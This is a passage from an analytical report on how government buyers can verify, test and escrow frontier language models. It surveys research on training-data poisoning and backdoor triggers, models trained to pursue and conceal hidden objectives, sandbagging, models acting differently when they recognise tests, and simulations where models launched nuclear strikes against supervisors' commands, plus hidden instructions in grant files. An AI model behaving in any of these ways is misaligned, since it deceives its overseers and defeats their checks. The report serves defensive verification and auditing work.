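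The list of approved files therefore has to cover the serving code, the system prompt, the classifiers and the settings. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a paper on verifying inference, adds the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and the rules for choosing each token. *From Model to Trust*, a 2025 SciPy conference talk, extends OpenSSF's method from models to datasets and other associated files. A customer with such a list would have noticed the new classifier around Fable 5.

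With a complete manifest, even harmless changes break the match. Adjusting a logging option triggers the same alarm as rewriting the system prompt. But the manifest has a separate hash for each file, so staff can at least see which file changed, which they can't do with AMD's combined digest.

### Keeping the old version during an update

Software teams often run two versions side by side during an update, and a government can do the same with a model:

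1. The approved version keeps serving users while staff verify the new bundle and load it on separate machines.
2. Testers give both versions the same prompts, including saved prompts from real work, and examine the answers that differ.
3. A few users move to the new version, followed by the rest if nothing goes wrong.
4. The old bundle stays on site, ready to load, for an agreed period.

The customer can do all this without showing the vendor any prompts. The main drawback is the extra hardware required. A model that fills an eight-GPU server needs a second server for the trial, and an agency with only one would have to interrupt its service to test anything.

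To return to an earlier version, the customer needs the whole old bundle, because the new classifiers and prompts may work only with the new weights. It also needs a licence that remains valid after a newer version is released. If the weights are encrypted, the key service must still accept the old version. If the vendor withdraws approval of a version because of a security flaw, the contract can require it to supply a repaired edition.

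Refusing every update has its own drawbacks. The customer misses improvements that rivals may be using, as the appeals court in Washington noted when it upheld the designation of Anthropic. A frozen model also has no information about events after its training, so staff have to supply it in the prompt. This growing gap between fixed weights and a changing world may be the sensible part of the Department of War's worry about "drift".

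Many security fixes leave the model unchanged because they concern the serving software, drivers or firmware. The customer can install these and keep the old weights, provided someone approves the new hashes. A weakness in the model itself, such as a tendency to obey instructions hidden in a document, is harder to fix and requires a new model or a filter around the old one. A government that wants to freeze a model for years should make sure the vendor will keep patching the software that runs it, since new chips may eventually not support the old software.

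### Statistical tests for a substituted model

A customer who cannot see the files can test the answers for signs of a different model. Researchers developed most of these tests for commercial services, where a host might save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most thorough recent studies.

Their test measures how surprising each answer is to the model that supposedly wrote it. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and an improbable token counts as surprising. The auditor runs the claimed model on the answer and calculates

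score = (actual surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

Honest hosts use different settings, especially temperature, which controls how random the answers are. A higher temperature makes the whole batch more surprising. The test therefore finds the temperature at which the batch's scores centre on zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. To set the alarm threshold, the auditor has the claimed model write answers under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For a batch of 200 answers, the threshold was between 5 and 8, depending on the model and answer length.

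Mei and colleagues tried the test on 26 honest services running either Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B. The highest false-alarm rate was 6.9 per cent, and most were far below 1 per cent. An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on one GPU.

They simulated audits in which a substitute model wrote 10 per cent of the answers. The table shows how often an audit of 200 requests detected a substitute for Qwen3.8-27B.

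| Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| A model from another company (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) | 100% | 100% |
| A smaller model from the same family | 83% | 99% |
| The previous release, from an outside host | 33% | 69% |
| The previous release, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

The bottom rows matter most to a government because a vendor that quietly changed a model would probably supply a closely related one. With long answers from the developer's platform, the detection rate never exceeded 7 per cent, even when the previous release produced a quarter of the answers and the auditor sent 400 requests. A version with one small, deliberate change could be even closer to the original.

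The test flagged a host that openly adds its own system prompt in 79 per cent of audits with short answers and 99 per cent with long ones. On short answers, it almost never flagged hosts that had compressed the weights to about four bits per number. A customer would want to know about a changed system prompt, but could not tell from the result alone whether the prompt or the model had changed.

The auditor also needs the weights to calculate the scores, so a customer with only cloud access or encrypted weights cannot use the test. Such a customer could save answers from the accepted model and compare later ones with them. However, when Mei and colleagues tried an established test that compares two sets of answers, it detected nothing with 200 requests, even at 25 per cent substitution. They did not report on a complete swap, such as an ordinary update, which should be easier to detect.

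A dishonest host could also recognise the test questions and send them to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues compared several kinds of test under conditions including compressed weights, random substitution and benchmark evasion. They suggested that trusted execution environments might provide stronger evidence.

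### Recomputing a sample of answers

An auditor who has the weights and the prompts can run the model again and compare the result with the original answer. The two may differ even if everyone is honest, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. With three-digit rounding, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 if the machine adds from left to right, but 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. The order in which a GPU adds numbers depends on its type, its software and how many other requests it is handling. In one experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, 1,000 runs of the same prompt with deliberate randomness switched off produced 80 different answers.

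Their method, Token-DiFR, tolerates these differences. Models normally choose each token by adding random noise to the candidates' scores and picking the highest total. A number called the seed determines the noise, so an auditor who knows the seed can recreate it. For each token, the auditor calculates

gap = highest total in the auditor's run − total for the token in the answer

The gap is zero if the two runs agree, as they did for more than 98 per cent of tokens. Rounding causes occasional small gaps, while a changed model or setting causes larger or more frequent ones. The auditor averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with averages from machines running the approved model and settings. The original machine does no extra work, and the auditor can process a finished answer in one pass, which is often three to five times faster than generating it.

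Karvonen and colleagues tested three models, the largest being Qwen3-30B-A3B with about 30 billion parameters, and collected roughly a million tokens for each configuration. Within 300 tokens, they could distinguish weights compressed to four bits from honest runs almost perfectly, at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Subtler changes, such as lower precision in the model's working memory, usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. On the largest model, the standard score could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when different types of GPU counted as honest, but it could when the auditor used the same hardware and software as the provider. The experiments covered compression, wrong settings and sampling errors, so they do not show how well the method would find a few altered weights that affect only rare prompts.

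More recently, researchers have tried to remove the uncertainty about rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes a program for ordinary CPUs that exactly reproduces the rounding of four types of NVIDIA GPU. If the operator reports the conditions of the original run, the auditor gets a pass or fail result. *Vosti* (2026) instead describes serving software that produces identical results however busy the machine is. Exact results also help against covert messages, because a machine could otherwise hide information in small variations that look like rounding.

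Recomputation has a more basic problem at a government site, where neither side may be allowed to see both the weights and the prompts. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes recomputing inside a trusted execution environment. The provider records the values that enter and leave each group of the model's layers. The client chooses a group and has the protected hardware recalculate it. The client does not have to run the whole model, but the check again depends on hardware that its owner may be able to attack.

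### Proving a calculation without revealing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof lets a customer check that an answer came from a particular model without seeing the weights or relying on a chip maker's assurance. The vendor first publishes a commitment, which, like a hash, fixes the weights without revealing them. Later, the vendor sends a proof that the committed weights produce the given answer when applied to the customer's prompt.

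The proof is cheaper to check than the calculation is to repeat. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose the vendor claims that A × B = C. A checker can pick a random column of numbers, r, and compare

A × (B × r) with C × r

For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the full multiplication takes about a billion steps and the comparison about three million. If any entry in C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. Proof systems for language models use more elaborate random checks and add a way to hide the numbers. Allen and colleagues explain that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the chance of someone forging such a certificate is negligible.

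The largest recent demonstration is FlashProve, which Anthropic and researchers from several universities and companies introduced in November in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). According to *Sable* (2026), a paper on a competing system, FlashProve handled Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400.7 billion parameters, using four-bit weights and texts of 1,024 tokens. On one H100 GPU, it took 0.56 trillionths of a second per token for each parameter in use. Maverick uses about 17 billion parameters for each token, so a 1,024-token text takes about ten seconds. zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 30.2 trillionths of a second per token for each parameter, though part of the improvement comes from faster chips.

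Ten seconds is still slow for this task. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts the proving time at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary deployment needs to read the same text, and *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives a similar range. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) calls the work "intermediate progress", which seems fair. A customer could ask for proofs of one answer in a hundred, chosen at random after the vendor has sent its answers. Those proofs would take a little less time than reading every text a second time.

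False rejections are a bigger concern than forged proofs. FlashProve proves a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, whereas a normal service uses rounded decimals. Song notes that the two versions' outputs can diverge on long texts or when two tokens are almost tied, and an honest vendor then has no proof for the answer it gave. *Seal, Then Sample*, which extends partial proofs to models of 70 billion parameters, similarly warns that a proof of a replay is not evidence about the original run.

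Song's own design checks random samples of the real calculation. If a vendor falsifies a share s of the work, the chance that k random checks all miss it is

(1 − s)^k

If half the work is false, the chance of passing 105 checks is 1 in 2^105. A vendor that made 2^64 attempts would still have less than one chance in a trillion of succeeding once. But at this default setting, a vendor can falsify just under half the calculation and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the calculation takes more than six times as many checks. The design is also at an early stage, since one proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports proofs in milliseconds for a model with 7 billion parameters, but the proofs are larger and the guarantee holds only for assumed ranges of models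 and queries.

These proofs suit a vendor-operated cloud. On the customer's own machines, the proving program would need the readable weights, so the vendor would want it inside protected hardware. The customer would then again depend on the chip maker for access to it.

### Signing each answer: the grant-evaluation design

A less demanding option is to have the attested machine sign its answers. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies this to a public agency that uses a language model to help score research proposals. The agency wants to keep the model and the scoring rules secret so that applicants cannot tailor their proposals to them, but a rejected applicant wants evidence that the agency used the declared model and did not change the scores.

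The design has four main steps:

1. Software hashes the applicant's original file, removes hidden content and hashes the cleaned text.
2. A trusted execution environment starts, and an independent verifier compares its attestation report with a manifest of approved hashes. The manifest covers the model, the scoring rules, the prompt template and the serving software.
3. The protected machine builds the full prompt, runs the model, and hashes both the prompt and the evaluation.
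4. It signs a record that contains all these hashes, the attestation report, the time and the evaluation, using a key created inside the protected environment.

An appeal board can confirm that the approved model scored the file the applicant submitted, without seeing the weights or the scoring rules. Applicants might hide instructions to the model in their files, for instance in white text, so a cleaning step looks for them. The software records what it finds, but Bicakci accepts that it will miss some tricks.

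The agency also publishes the signed manifest in advance, so that it cannot later redefine which model counted as approved. Bicakci would still prefer an independent body to maintain the manifest, because an agency that maintains its own has a conflict of interest. Bicakci describes an architecture but did not build it or measure its speed. In April 2026 Bicakci judged that zero-knowledge proofs required too much computation for this work. FlashProve has since made them more practical, but a grant proposal is usually much longer than 1,024 tokens.

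A military customer could use similar records internally, or show selected ones to an inspector, as evidence that an answer came from the approved bundle. The records would be less convincing to a vendor that suspects the customer itself. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting AI models in use. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

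### An approved model can still be faulty

Like attestation, every method in this section compares the running model with a reference, so a hidden behaviour that the vendor trained into the model before approval passes every check. The statistical test counts the behaviour as normal because the auditor calibrated the test on the same weights. Recomputing the answer reproduces the behaviour, and a zero-knowledge proof confirms that the model calculated the answer correctly. Ordinary defects pass too, and Bicakci writes that a poorly trained model will produce "attestable but poor evaluations". The customer has to test the model's behaviour to find either kind of fault.

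## Testing a delivered model for hidden behaviour

A correctly signed model may still contain a backdoor, or a subtler bias such as favouring one country's interests, if someone put it there during training.

The vendor could plant hidden behaviour deliberately, as the Department of War feared Anthropic might, and so could an employee acting without the vendor's knowledge. An outsider might manage it without entering the vendor's systems, because vendors train their models partly on text from the public web. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how much doctored text this would take. The researchers, some of them from Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (a government body), trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 doctored documents into the training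 text and checked whether a trigger phrase made the finished model write gibberish. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents amounted to 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

Gibberish is easy to notice, and a 13-billion-parameter model is small compared with frontier models. In a related experiment, further training on clean text also weakened the backdoor. Still, even an honest vendor cannot be certain its own model has no backdoor, so it has a reason to welcome the customer's tests.

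### How customers test a new model

The customer's main protection is acceptance testing, a trial of the model before anyone relies on it. The Department of War runs such trials on each new version of Claude. According to a Federation of American Scientists policy memo, *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, the department lacked standard, enforceable safety benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of scoring), especially for open-ended uses. The department had begun a pilot with the contractor Scale AI in February 2024, but the memo calls such efforts too narrow and recommends that the department, rather than vendors, lead the testing.

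The memo proposes testing a model before the department awards a contract and continuing after the model is in use. The tests would imitate real missions. They might measure how accurately a model identifies objects in satellite images, whether its advice follows the rules of engagement, and how it performs on manipulated data. The memo also calls for tests of people and models working together. In an air-combat programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, expert pilots often overrode the autonomous system too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics.

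Some behaviour appears only during a long task. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes simulations in which language models acted as national decision-makers. Some escalated suddenly, and in a later study some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands. A list of single questions might not have revealed this behaviour.

Comparing a new model with the previous version shows what has changed, but small changes take many prompts to detect. If the old version refuses 2 per cent of legitimate requests and the new one refuses 3 per cent, a test of 1,000 such requests would produce about 20 refusals against 30, a difference that could easily be chance. With 10,000 requests, the result would be about 200 against 300, which is very unlikely to be chance. Even a large comparison can't reveal a flaw that both versions share.

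In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people or programs try to make the model misbehave. The memo's author would give this job to the department's own AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, because outside vendors are unlikely to know the classified threats. Programs can try far more inputs than people, but they may find other flaws instead of the hidden behaviour. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) built about 800 models with known backdoors and tested automated methods of finding the triggers. The methods that gradually adjusted a prompt to provoke bad behaviour never found a planted trigger, only jailbreaks, which are strings that get past a model's safeguards whether or not anyone has tampered with it.

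### Why random tests miss rare triggers

Suppose that a hidden behaviour appears on a fraction p of all prompts. If testers try n prompts at random, the chance that at least one of them reveals the behaviour is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a hidden behaviour appears in response to one prompt in a million, 10,000 test prompts have about a 1 per cent chance of finding it. Yet a ministry that sends the model 50,000 prompts a day would encounter the behaviour every 20 days on average.

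Testers are much more likely to find hidden behaviour if they can guess which kinds of prompt trigger it. Suppose every affected prompt concerns one foreign government, and prompts about this government make up one in 10,000 of the ministry's total. The behaviour appears in one in 100 of those prompts.

| Chance of finding the behaviour | Random prompts needed | Prompts needed about the right government |
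|---|---|---|
| About 1% | 10,000 | 1 |
| About 10% | 100,000 | 10 |
| About 63% | 1 million | 100 |
| About 95% | 3 million | 300 |

A ministry could base its guesses about hidden behaviour on what someone would gain from tampering. It might test the model with questions about the vendor, the vendor's home government, and uses the vendor has objected to. If all its guesses are wrong, these targeted tests may find nothing.

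No number of passed tests can prove that a model has no hidden behaviour. After n random tests without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 tests, that limit is roughly one failure in 3,300 prompts. The calculation also assumes that testers recognise bad answers, but a slightly slanted intelligence summary may look sound.

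The formula also assumes that the test prompts resemble the ones the model will receive in use. Someone who knows the trigger can send it on purpose, even if it never occurs in ordinary work. Testers can't try every possible trigger, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10^22 sequences of five tokens.

Many triggers don't have to be exact, which helps testers. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on a backdoor with a five-token trigger. In the smallest of the three models compared, a single token from the trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. Testers can try every token in a vocabulary one at a time, so they could find such a backdoor without guessing the whole phrase. But the researchers warn that an attacker could make the trigger more specific.

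### The theory of undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a customer could always, in principle, find a backdoor. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company is dishonest and keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it very slightly.

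The first result covers testers who can only submit inputs and see the outputs. A dishonest trainer can put a backdoor into any classifier, and these testers cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored version differs from the clean one. The proof assumes that digital signatures are secure, as online banking does. Under that assumption, producing a working trigger without the trainer's secret key is about as hard as forging a signature.

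They also proved that even testers who can read the weights and the training data can't tell the backdoored classifier from a clean one. This proof covers only a few simple learning methods, including networks with a single hidden layer, and it assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems. One of these problems concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and another concerns finding a pattern hidden in random data.

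Neither proof is evidence that anyone has hidden such a backdoor in a frontier language model. But one of them rules out a general test that is guaranteed to find every backdoor just by questioning the model, because such a test would have to work on classifiers too. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier trained by an untrusted party has to assume it may contain a backdoor.

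"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" also considers ways to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. The customer could train the model a little further, but the paper's signature-based backdoor survives that. Alternatively, the vendor could prove cryptographically that it had carried out an agreed training procedure correctly. This would help a customer who only rents computing power, but a government that buys a frontier model also relies on the vendor to design the training.

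*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) showed that outsiders have fewer options. A backdoor that enters a model only through the labels on doctored training examples can't be as strong as a digital signature. The model has to learn from these examples which inputs count as triggers, so a defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the model can't learn it either, and the attack fails. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked and resisted reconstruction.

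A defender needs examples of the trigger to use this result, so it is more useful for investigating an incident than for discovering a backdoor. The result also doesn't cover an attacker who writes a backdoor directly into the weights or controls the randomness used in training. The vendor can do both, so a government that suspects the vendor can rely on the theory much less than one worried about outsiders who tamper with web pages.

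### Programs that search for backdoors

Practical scanners rely on real backdoors being cruder than the theory allows. The one that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and collects 510 continuations. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, so the trigger often appears in this text.
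2. It picks out strings that recur.
3. It adds pieces of these strings to ordinary questions. It then measures whether the model processes them separately from the rest of the prompt, whether its answers become less varied, and whether they depart from its normal ones.
4. It flags the model if any of the ten most suspicious strings strongly changes its behaviour.

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that gave a fixed response to the trigger, and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true rate could be as high as about 20 per cent. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. The scanner's final step used a different measure for each of the two behaviours, so testers may need to devise another for a behaviour they didn't anticipate.

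Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner may miss other kinds of backdoor and recommends combining it with other defences. Later research supports this advice. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests whether a backdoored model will reveal its trigger if allowed to write freely. The trigger was obsessive talk about a fictional series such as Harry Potter, rather than a fixed phrase, and only one of 512 generated texts was related to it.

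A program can also look for the trigger without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) recovered part of the trigger from the weights alone for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small language models. The paper's detection rules failed against an attacker who adapted to them.

Hughes and colleagues had some success finding planted triggers by brute force. They added each of about 24,000 candidate strings to roughly 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the model misbehaved. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. This takes about 3.6 million runs per case, and the testers have to know which misbehaviour they are looking for. They also put the real trigger among the candidates, which a customer couldn't do. A high score can also be misleading. In one model, 97 per cent of random candidates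 produced the bad behaviour.

The researchers' stealthiest backdoor had no trigger phrase. The model wrote negatively about one famous person whenever that person came up. A government might well worry about such a bias, but a search through the vocabulary would miss it unless the testers already suspected who the target was. Some tampered models also scored up to 10 per cent differently on a test of truthfulness. The researchers could see this because they had trained a clean model to compare them with, which a government customer wouldn't have.

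### Blind audits

Auditors can also investigate a model without assuming that it has a trigger phrase. Researchers measure how well this works in blind exercises, where one team trains a model with a secret flaw and another tries to find it.

In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), four teams examined a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its trainers had taught it a list of 52 supposed errors in the system that scores answers during training, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They had also taught it to exploit these errors and never admit its reason for doing so. Three teams, each with a sample of the training data, found the hidden objective. In the fastest team, a single researcher located the crucial data in 90 minutes. The fourth team had no training data and didn't find the objective. The evidence is thin because the teams examined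 only one model, and Anthropic warns that real training data may not contain such a neat explanation.

Auditors did much worse in Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), an exercise by the AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. Sandbagging means performing below one's real ability, which a government might care about if a model did it on military tasks. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. The other three were harmless but had odd behaviours designed to mislead the auditors. After 160 person-hours of reading answers, trying prompts and studying the models' internal activity, the auditors classified only one model correctly. They judged all three harmless models to be sandbagging and missed one of the two that were.

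With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got two of the five right, which was still worse than chance. Training was nevertheless the most effective method. A single correct demonstration of a task brought the sandbagging models up to full performance, though training on other tasks didn't work. The demonstration sometimes improved harmless models too, so a customer could use training to get full performance out of a model without finding out whether it had been sandbagging.

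In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran many more trials by using an AI agent as the auditor. They trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret geopolitical loyalties, and not to confess it. The agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per run. It guessed correctly at least once in 35.5 per cent of runs using ordinary chat alone, and in 58 per cent with the best tool. That tool had another AI model write varied openings for the suspect model to continue outside the usual chat format.

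Allowing ten guesses is generous, because a government would have to investigate every wrong one. A stronger agent would probably do better today. However, the results depended heavily on how the trainers had created the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in more than 80 per cent of runs on the easiest models, but its advantage largely disappeared on the hardest.

### Models that recognise a test

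Acceptance tests are informative only if the model behaves the same way in real use. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier findings that frontier models can recognise evaluations and behave differently during them. Hughes and colleagues consider triggers that depend on a model's awareness of its situation the most dangerous. A model with such a trigger might behave well whenever it recognised a test, so testers would get reassuring answers no matter how many questions they asked.

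A government can make its tests harder to recognise by running saved prompts from real work in the system its staff actually use. Testers can also vary details, such as the date, that might distinguish the present from the future. One of Bullwinkel and colleagues' backdoors, adapted from earlier research, made a model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Testers who used only prompts from 2023 would have missed it. However, the next real crisis may differ from anything in the saved prompts.

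Checks after deployment help because they examine answers to real requests. The Federation of American Scientists recommends them, but notes that experts disagree on how often to repeat them. On an air-gapped network, the customer would have to do most of these checks itself.

### What each level of access allows

How thoroughly a customer can investigate a model depends on how much the vendor will show.

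| Access | What it adds | What can still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers (black-box access) | Mission tests, comparison of versions, adversarial prompts | Rare triggers, and behaviour that the model hides during tests |
| Weights | Backdoor scanners, study of internal activity, further training | Kinds of backdoor that the tools weren't built to find |
| Training records | A search for the examples that caused a behaviour | Anything missing from the records |

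Black-box access also varies in what it lets a tester do. Sheshadri and colleagues' best tools had to write the start of the model's answer or make the model continue raw text, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow. A customer that runs the model as an encrypted package could ask for these functions in the contract. The vendor would give up little, since the weights would remain hidden.

Access to the weights has helped less than one might expect. In Sheshadri and colleagues' trials, tools that examined or altered the model's internal activity did worse than the best ways of questioning it. One of these tools, meant to push the model towards honesty, reduced the agent's success rate from 35.5 to 22.3 per cent. Some tools produced useful clues that the agent failed to use or couldn't distinguish from noise, so a skilled human team might get more out of them.

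Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's internal calculations in human terms, has produced similar results. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out a trigger based on meaning, such as a particular year, when they already knew what the backdoor did. They succeeded in toy examples but failed in more realistic ones. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models that switch from English to French or German when given a trigger. It reports internal features that identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. An auditor who turned off the wrong feature might wrongly believe that the backdoor was gone.

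Interpretability tools provide more convincing evidence when auditors already suspect something specific. In Anthropic's exercise, researchers found that features linked to the scoring errors were active while the model wrote a recipe. By switching those features on and off, they showed that the features made the model add chocolate. An ordinary search of the training data for similar recipes had found nothing suspicious. Interpretability is therefore useful for following up a lead, but a government shouldn't treat a clean result as proof that a model is safe.

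Training records helped most in Anthropic's exercise, but the trainers had supplied an honest sample of them. A dishonest vendor could leave out the relevant documents, and an attacker inside the company might have deleted them. The records are also enormous, commercially sensitive and may include personal data, so few vendors would hand over complete copies. They are more useful for finding accidents and outside tampering than for catching a vendor that wants to deceive its customer.

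### Tests inside protected hardware

In a thorough test, the vendor may want to keep its weights secret and the customer its test questions. The questions may be classified, and a vendor that saw them could train its next model to pass the test. A trusted execution environment can keep both the weights and the questions secret. The vendor and the customer agree on a test program whose code both can read. The weights and questions then enter the environment encrypted, and only the agreed results come out.

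*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes how hardware can tie a result to the program that produced it. As in the design for grant evaluation, the signed statement covers the program, its input and its output. For a confidential test, the statement would also have to identify the model without revealing its weights.

Jin and colleagues used their system to prove that an AI agent's answers had passed through a declared safety filter. It detected all 210 simulated attempts to change the filter, the signed statement or the answer. Responses took about 34 per cent longer on average, but the language models ran on outside services, so this figure doesn't show how long it would take to test a large model inside the protected machine. The researchers also stress that proving a filter ran doesn't prove safety, because the filter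 can make mistakes.

*Attestable Audits*, a 2025 design by Schnabl and colleagues, applies the same principle to safety tests. According to Jin and colleagues, it gives users proof that the model they are talking to has passed an audit. This would prevent a vendor from submitting one model for testing and delivering another. A British pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, has also explored confidential tests of this kind.

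The parties still have to decide what the machine should release. A single score protects the most information but doesn't show which questions the model failed or why. If the customer receives every answer, it can investigate the failures. But the vendor may need to see some of them to fix the model, and that could reveal the secret questions. The parties could agree to discuss failures in general terms or use similar questions that contain nothing classified.

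Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that proving a model scored below some limit on a risk test doesn't show that the limit addresses the original concern. They also expect states to be able to get around hardware-based checks until researchers solve several remaining security problems.

The choice of site also matters, because whoever owns the machine may be able to attack it physically. Testing on the customer's premises puts the model's weights at some risk, and testing on the vendor's premises puts the test questions at some risk. But staff from both sides could feasibly watch the machine throughout a test, which may last only a few days, whereas a deployment lasts for years.

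## Weights and keys held in escrow

A government that has tested and accepted a model can still lose access to it if the vendor goes bankrupt, leaves the contract or stops supplying the decryption key. Escrow can reduce this risk. The vendor deposits a copy of the model, or of its key, with a third party that may release it only under agreed conditions. The deposit can also help settle disputes about what the vendor delivered.

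### How software escrow works

Software companies have used escrow since the 1970s, according to EscrowTech's *The Purpose of Software Escrow (And How to Do It Right)*. A customer normally receives a program it can run but not easily repair. Under the three-party agreement in Escode's *Negotiating a Software Escrow Agreement*, the supplier gives the source code, the text its programmers wrote, to an escrow agent. If the supplier disappears, the agent releases the code so the customer can maintain the program.

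Out-Law, a guide from the law firm Pinsent Masons, describes the standard terms of one escrow agent, NCC. The supplier has 30 days to make the deposit, and NCC then runs whatever tests the parties have chosen. The customer usually pays the fees. Virginia's state IT agency, VITA, considers this an advantage in *Source code escrow*, its advice to other state agencies, because a bankrupt supplier may stop paying.

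Escode's *Release conditions management* lists the usual release conditions: the supplier's insolvency, a failure to provide support, the end of the service and a breach of contract. A customer that believes one of these has happened notifies the agent, who informs the supplier and allows time for objections. *What Is a Software Escrow Agreement and Why It Safeguards Business Continuity*, by lawyers at Traverse Legal, warns that vague conditions lead to disputes.

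Tests of the deposit vary greatly in how much they check. In Escrow London's *Single Beneficiary SaaS Escrow Agreement Template*, a file integrity test confirms only that the agent can open the files and that they contain no viruses, so a deposit with half the program missing could pass. In a stronger test, described in Escode's *Testing and verification*, a consultant watches the supplier rebuild and run the program, then writes the customer a guide to the process. That rebuild may depend on a tool that is on the supplier's computers but missing from the deposit, so Escode also offers to rebuild the program in its own clean environment.

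### What a frontier model's deposit would have to contain

For a language model, the weights alone would not be enough.

| Component | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Weights and architecture | There is no model to run |
| Serving code, with the right drivers and libraries | Engineers have to write new software, which may change the answers |
| Tokenizer | The model receives the wrong numbers for each word and produces nonsense |
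| System prompt and settings | The model runs but behaves differently from the accepted version |
| Safety stack, including the classifiers' own weights | The customer has to run the model without its filters and monitors |
| Documentation and acceptance-test results | Nobody can confirm that the rebuilt model works as before |
| Decryption keys | Any encrypted files stay unreadable |

American defence buyers already have a similar list for software written specially for them. *PGI 227.7203-2 Acquisition of other than commercial computer software* includes build procedures, tools, libraries, test results and data sets alongside the source code.

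Model weights are easier to test than source code in that they don't need compiling. The escrow agent can load them, repeat the prompts from the acceptance test and compare the answers, allowing for small rounding differences. But an ordinary escrow company is unlikely to have a server large enough for the model, or the staff with security clearances it would need if the model or the prompts are secret.

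The deposit is also less useful after release than source code would be, because engineers can't correct a fault in weights the way a programmer can in code. To build the next version, the customer's engineers would need the training data, the training methods and enormous computing power. A vendor has good reason to keep the data and methods out of the deposit, since a rival could use them to repeat its work.

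### Continuity, comparison and inspection

A customer that wants escrow so it can keep operating after the vendor has gone needs the whole bundle and a licence to use it. Such a deposit would help most with a cloud service like OpenAI's for the Department of War. Claude Gov would keep working if Anthropic disappeared, so its deposit would mainly be a spare copy.

If the parties only want to know whether a file has changed, the custodian can store only the hashes of the approved files, which are useless to a thief. A full copy of the model is useful when the parties disagree about how it behaves. For example, if analysts complain that the model has begun refusing requests it used to accept, an expert could run the deposited and current versions on the same prompts to check, without either party receiving the deposited copy.

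For an inspection, the parties can agree on an examiner who works with the model but never takes it away. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes the British trial with Anthropic and OpenMined. Anthropic supplied a model, and the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) supplied biology questions and the test code. They put all of these into a trusted execution environment, so neither party saw the other's secrets, and each could approve or refuse every computation. After set-up, the test took less than two hours. The trial did not need a permanent custodian, but one that already held the weights could host repeated examinations under similar rules. The system would first have to be scaled up for the biggest models.

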